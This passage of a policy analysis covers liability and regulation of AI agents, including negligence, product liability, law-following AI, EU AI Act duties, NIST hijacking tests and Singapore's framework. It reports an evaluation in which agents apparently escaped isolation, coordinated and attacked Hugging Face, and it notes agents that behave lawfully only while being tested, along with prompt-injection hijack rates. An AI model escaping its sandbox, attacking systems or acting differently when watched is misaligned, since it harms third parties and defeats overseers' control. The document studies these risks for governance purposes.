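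The strongest objection to making providers pay is that they can't anticipate everything users will ask agents to do. They would face a risk they can't price, and might withdraw useful agents or charge careful users for losses that careless ones cause. Gabison and Xian suggested that providers and users could divide the risk by contract once the law makes clear who is liable by default. That could work between two companies with lawyers, but a consumer who clicks "I agree" has no real chance to negotiate.

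Product liability is narrower because it requires a defect in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. US courts often impose it without proof of fault, though in design cases they may ask whether a safer design was available, which is close to a negligence test. Software has features of both a product and a service, and Gabison and Xian argued that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous. Services usually fall under negligence. The cheesecake buyer faces a more basic obstacle, because US product liability generally covers injury and damage to other property but not purely financial loss.

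The law could instead treat the agent like an employee and make its principal pay for the harm it causes. This protects outsiders well, because if a company's purchasing agent damages a supplier's systems, the supplier can hold the company liable without proving that a manager was careless. But in the ticket case the principal is the user, so the rule leaves the loss with the person who complained. It also gives principals the incentive Kolt worried about, because companies are often not liable in this way for independent contractors, whom they control less closely than employees.

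Finally, the law could make the agent a legal person and require it to carry insurance, which Shavit and colleagues mentioned as one of the more radical proposals. Victims would receive money even if nobody could establish what each of four companies had done. Desai and Riedl objected that companies would use their agents' legal personality to shield themselves from liability. The benefit to victims also comes from the insurance, which the law could require without making the agent a person, as many countries do for cars.

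Of these, negligence combined with a duty to test and keep records seems the most workable for ordinary purchases. The case for strict liability strengthens as losses grow and as outsiders find it harder to see how an agent works.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

Compensation comes after harm, whereas the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is meant to prevent it. Developers would design agents that refuse to break the law, even when the person they work for tells them to. The article uses a demanding definition of AI agents, as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and warns that such systems could commit many of the offences that people commit with computers.

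Under agency law, a human employee who commits fraud on a manager's orders is still responsible for the fraud, which gives employees a reason to refuse. If an AI agent has no duty to obey the law, a principal can get illegal work from it that a person might have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that the law could give AI agents duties without making them legal persons with rights. They were especially concerned about governments, and in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan urged officials to verify that agents will obey the law, even under contrary instructions, before giving them government power.

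In the invoice fraud described earlier, a law-following agent would refuse to send the false invoices if it could tell they were false. But it could still buy the wrong ticket, because doing so is legal. The proposal therefore complements liability rules but can't replace them.

The most serious objection is that lawmakers wrote most laws for people. Many offences depend on intent, and courts have no settled way to decide what an AI agent intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that conduct that is harmless when people do it may become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. An agent could obey every existing law and still cause harm that legislators did not foresee. For example, large numbers of agents might learn to get around rules against manipulating financial markets.

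It is also hard to check whether an agent follows the law, because an agent that recognises a test can behave lawfully until the test is over. Cohen and colleagues warned of this in long-term planning agents. O'Keefe and colleagues called their account only a first step. More than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields met in August 2025 to work on the research agenda, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

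### What courts and legislatures have decided

Courts have so far applied existing law to simpler systems than the agents in these proposals. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer relied on the airline's website chatbot, which wrongly said that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

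The decision came from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It concerned a company's own chatbot on its own website, so it didn't involve a dispute between a developer, a deployer and a user. Still, it suggests that blaming the software will be a weak defence, and the tribunal needed only ordinary negligence law to reach its decision.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a software supplier can be held liable. Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability when he applied for jobs at other companies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed much of the case to continue, reasoning that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates to it. "Agent" here means the company, not its software. The judge also warned that treating software decisions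 differently from human ones could undermine discrimination law. She found only that the claim was plausible, not that Workday had discriminated.

The EU considered liability rules specific to AI and then abandoned them. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped victims sue for negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's AI Act sets safety duties but does not itself give victims a right to compensation.

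The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, remains in place. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. Victims need not prove negligence, and courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This does much to solve the problem of unknown error rates. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not purely financial loss. Under the directive, a manufacturer could be liable if its agent wipes a family's photographs, but not if it wastes $1,500 on a plane ticket.

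US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and governments sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Deployers could also be liable, for instance if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would prevent developers from using contract terms to escape their responsibilities, which addresses a weakness of existing software law that Desai and Riedl noted. The objection about unpredictable uses also applies to the bill, but less strongly than to general strict liability, because a claimant would still have to show a defect.

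### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that the agents had communicated with one another despite their supposed isolation and that hundreds had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). METR's findings do not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

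OpenAI trained the model, built the agents and started the evaluation, so it was model developer, deployer and user at once. That leaves little room to argue about which of the three should be liable, which was the hardest part of the ticket example. The case could test Kolt's question about the circumstances in which a company is liable, specifically whether liability covers behaviour that the company did not intend and may not have specifically predicted. Much may depend on how a court describes the harm. Few people would have predicted this attack on this company, but the state could cite OpenAI's own doubts about sandboxes in 2023 to argue that some kind of escape was foreseeable.

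## What did governments and standards bodies do?

By the end of 2025, the European Union had a general AI law that covers AI agents, the US federal government had run security tests, and Singapore had drafted security guidance. None of the three had adopted a binding law written specifically for agents. Most official guidance on agents came in 2026 and is voluntary.

### How the EU's AI Act covers agents

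The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they fall under two of the Act's definitions and that the rules for both apply. The model inside an agent is usually a "general-purpose AI model", which can competently do many different tasks. The agent as a whole is an "AI system", roughly a machine that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings.

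The Act's terms differ from those in the research papers. The company that builds an agent and offers it to others, which Shavit and colleagues called the deployer, is a "provider" in the Act. The Act's "deployer" is a person or organisation, such as an employer, that uses the system for more than personal purposes. In Shavit and colleagues' terms, most of the Act's duties fall on model developers and deployers, and fewer on users.

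The Act's requirements depend largely on what the agent is for. Few would apply to the agent that bought the unwanted ticket to Japan. Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that harmfully manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The ban would be relevant if the agent had pressured its user into the trip, but not if it bought the ticket by mistake.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information about them to the companies that build on them. The most capable models are classed as posing "systemic risk", and their developers must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. A model's autonomy and use of tools can count toward this classification.

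A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties and is meant to prevent large-scale harm. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), developers who follow the code must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also test how the model behaves when it uses tools and takes a series of actions, as it would in an agent.

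Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This is much less than the identification Chan and colleagues proposed, because companies don't have to reveal which agent is acting or for whom. The rule also protects people rather than websites, so an agent that fills in an airline's booking form without contacting anyone probably doesn't have to disclose anything.

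The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems intended for use in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and the administration of justice. Booking travel is not on the list. But a company that offered employers an agent for ranking job applicants would, as the provider, have to manage risks continuously, make the agent keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.

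These high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed areas and August 2027 for products. On 29 June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Other laws still apply in the meantime, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists many that can cover an agent alongside the AI Act, including the EU's data protection and cybersecurity rules.

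### Agents without a fixed purpose

In June 2025 The Future Society, a nonprofit, published *Ahead of the Curve*, an analysis by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet of how the EU AI Act applies to agents. Staes-Polet (2025) had presented the findings that April in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. *Ahead of the Curve* treats an agent as a general-purpose model with added "scaffolding", the software that connects it to tools, so one chapter of the Act covers the model and another covers the agent if its use is high-risk. It matches measures for governing agents to particular articles and finds that everyone from the model developer to the user has duties, with a special responsibility for model developers.

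It is practical to give model developers so much of the responsibility because training a model once not to reveal private data is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to prevent leaks separately. But developers can't foresee everything that might go wrong when one of those companies connects the model to, say, a payroll system, so developers and their customers need information from each other.

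The high-risk category is hard to apply to general-purpose agents because it depends on what a system is intended for, and these agents can do many things. A company might sell an agent for "office tasks" without mentioning recruitment, although customers could easily use it to reject job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues wrote that it was unsettled whether the company's own description would determine if the agent was high-risk, or whether authorities could look at how people actually use it.

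The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the company consistently rules out high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the company's own materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

Companies can still avoid some work by clearly ruling out high-risk uses. Under the Act as amended by the Digital Omnibus, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over its provider's duties. The original company must then share technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. A large company therefore has good reason to exclude recruitment in writing. A small firm that turns the agent into a recruitment tool anyway would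 have to meet the high-risk duties without the original company's help.

Even when an agent clearly counts as high-risk, Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's standards suit it. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, as there is in image recognition. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it decided well.

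An agent's performance can also vary greatly between settings. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but lost money by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved system did much better in Anthropic's offices later that year, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The Act requires companies to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but a figure measured in Anthropic's offices would have been of very little use to the newspaper.

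Gardhouse and Oueslati also pointed out, in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* (May 2026), that the code of practice recognises that agents can cause harm together even when no single agent's actions are harmful, but doesn't explain what model developers should do about this. A company can test its own agents together, but not with every agent its competitors will release.

### The United States: tests, then standards

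In the US, the main federal work on agents has come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. In January 2025, its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported on how easily attackers could hijack an agent by prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* found that the strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while new attacks designed for that model worked 81% of the time. Across five tasks an attacker might want done, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

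An agent that resists known attacks may still be easy to hijack. That weakens any rule that only requires a company to pass a fixed test, because attackers can study the agent and try again.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued the work on hijacking, and newer models remained vulnerable. In early 2026, its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, though some models resisted far better than others.

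Until the end of 2025, this US work was mainly research. On 8 January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure agents, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. Some of its questions resemble proposals by Chan and colleagues. For example, CAISI asked how far companies can already roll back an agent's unwanted actions and how they manage the risks when agents deal with counterparties. But all seven footnotes cite NIST's own publications, so nothing in the document shows that Chan and colleagues' research influenced it.

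CAISI announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative helps industry develop standards, supports open-source protocols, and researches the security and identity of agents. It places no duties on companies.

The most detailed proposal was a concept paper from earlier that month, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It suggested applying to agents the standards that businesses already use for logins and permissions. One of these is OAuth, which lets someone connect a calendar app to their email without giving the app their password. The email service issues a token that limits what the app can do. A company could give an agent a token that allows it to read invoices but not pay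 them. The paper also proposed linking each agent to a particular user and recording the agent's actions under its own identity, so that the records show whether an employee or an agent acted.

This resembles the identity binding and agent IDs that Chan and colleagues described, though the concept paper cites technical standards rather than their work. The project is also much narrower, since it would start with agents inside businesses and leave out agents from untrusted outside sources. It could help a company control its own purchasing agent, but it would not help the bakery in the earlier example find out who sent a false invoice.

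NIST's later blog post, *Back to the Future*, explains why consumer agents are a harder case. People often give an agent their password, so a website can't easily tell the agent from the person. Like Shavit and colleagues, NIST warns against relying too heavily on human approval.

By late 2026 the identity project had produced useful material but no finished guide:

- The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.
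- NIST had published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, was still inviting comments, and a draft project description was yet to come.
- A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, by Booth and colleagues (2026), appeared on 27 October.

"SI" in the project's name stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI since September 2026. CAISI has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

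Work on security was further along. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. These range from limiting the agents' access to notifying the government when something goes wrong. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to counter them, open for comment until 18 December.

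### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore published practical guidance sooner. In October 2025 its Cyber Security Agency opened a consultation on an addendum that extends its guidelines on securing AI systems to agents. The addendum advises organisations to map out each step an agent takes, so they can see where an attack would cause damage and choose protections accordingly. Both the addendum and the guidelines are voluntary.

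A broader framework followed on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, describes it as guidance for organisations that build their own agents or use someone else's. It has four parts:

- **Limiting risk beforehand:** an organisation should choose suitable tasks and restrict which tools and data the agent can use.
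- **Human accountability:** it should decide at which important points a person must approve what the agent does.
- **Technical controls:** it should test the agent and allow it to connect only to approved services.
- **User responsibility:** it should train the people who use the agent.

A company with a purchasing agent could follow all four of the Singapore framework's recommendations fairly easily. It could restrict the agent to office supplies, require approval for orders above $500, allow only ten suppliers and teach staff to check the orders. Much of this resembles the practices OpenAI published in 2023, but the Singapore framework is written for the organisation using the agent, which often has the clearest idea of what the agent should be allowed to do.

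The framework doesn't specify how much testing is enough, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. MDDI called it a "living document" and invited organisations to send in case studies. Singapore was preparing separate guidelines on testing agents.

### Which duties are binding?

Only the EU's rules in this table are binding. The last column shows similarities in content, not evidence of influence.

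| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Who must or should act | Research proposal it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Apply from August 2025 | Binding; the code of practice is voluntary | Model developers | OpenAI's testing before use |
| EU disclosure rule (Article 50) | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Binding | Providers, the companies that build and offer agents | Chan and colleagues' simplest identifiers |
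| EU high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding once they apply | Mainly providers, with some duties for organisations that use agents | OpenAI's testing, records and human approval |
| Singapore's security addendum | Consultation from October 2025 | Voluntary | Organisations that run agents | None closely; OpenAI's practices left out hijacking |
| Singapore's agent framework | 22 January 2026 | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use agents | OpenAI's practices |
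| NIST's identity concept paper | 5 February 2026 | Draft for comment | Nobody yet; aimed at businesses | Chan and colleagues' agent IDs and identity binding |
| US incident practices | October 2026 | Voluntary | Companies that train or test highly capable agents | OpenAI's monitoring and shutdown; DeepMind's incident reporting |

### Are rules specific to agents needed?

The most common position among responses to CAISI's request for information was that NIST should extend its existing guidance, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), which reviewed more than 80 substantive comments. Supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group. Other trade groups, such as BSA and TechNet, asked that any guidance remain voluntary.

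Perplexity and CrowdStrike, among others, told NIST that agents need at least one fixed control outside the model. They have a good argument where security is concerned, because companies already know how to restrict what a program can do, and those restrictions work even when an attacker has hijacked the model. For instance, if a payment system refuses every transfer above $500, an agent can't send $5,000, whatever instructions an attacker has planted.

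A law specific to agents would also have to define them. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things. If being an agent is a matter of degree, any legal threshold will include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, as the line Mitchell and colleagues drew at writing and running code did. A general law avoids this problem. The Commission considers the AI Act's definitions sufficient, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary and says it may develop further strategies if necessary.

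Gardhouse and colleagues reply that a law can formally cover agents and still govern them badly. They argue that the AI Act assumes a system has clear boundaries, its risks stay fairly stable and each company's role is easy to identify. All three assumptions may fail for agents, which can take on new tasks, use other companies' tools and start sub-agents. They also doubt that regulators have the staff and technical expertise to keep up, and conclude that policymakers must change their approach soon. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, also urged NIST to address "deeper security and trustworthiness issues". Cohen and colleagues went much further in 2024, calling for a ban on some agents.

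Incident reporting supports both sides to some extent, because the old definition of an incident was inadequate but agencies could add a new one without a new law. US rules define a cybersecurity incident partly as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or security policies. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definitions don't fit an agent that has permission to act but causes harm. For example, an agent with permission to delete old files might delete the wrong ones, with no intruder involved. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced a separate term, "control incident", for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the limits its operator set.

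This suggests changing existing rules where they fail, rather than writing a separate law for all agents. The EU could, for example, remove the exception that lets companies withhold documentation from firms that adapt their agents, and explain who must prevent harm when agents from different companies interact. Neither change requires a perfect definition of an agent. Such changes may not be enough for the most capable agents, because better documentation would not make an agent safe if it could escape human control.

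The case for keeping the rules voluntary is weaker. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no published safety evaluation for most of the highly autonomous agents it covered. Companies readily adopt measures that protect their own systems, but they have less reason to pay for ones that mainly protect outsiders.

Voluntary standards can still acquire legal weight. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use a published NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and expect insurers and government buyers to require it. That would give companies a strong reason to comply. But it could also favour companies whose technology NIST chose, and small developers might struggle with standards designed for the largest firms. For agent identity, this is still some way off, because NIST has not yet published even a draft project description.
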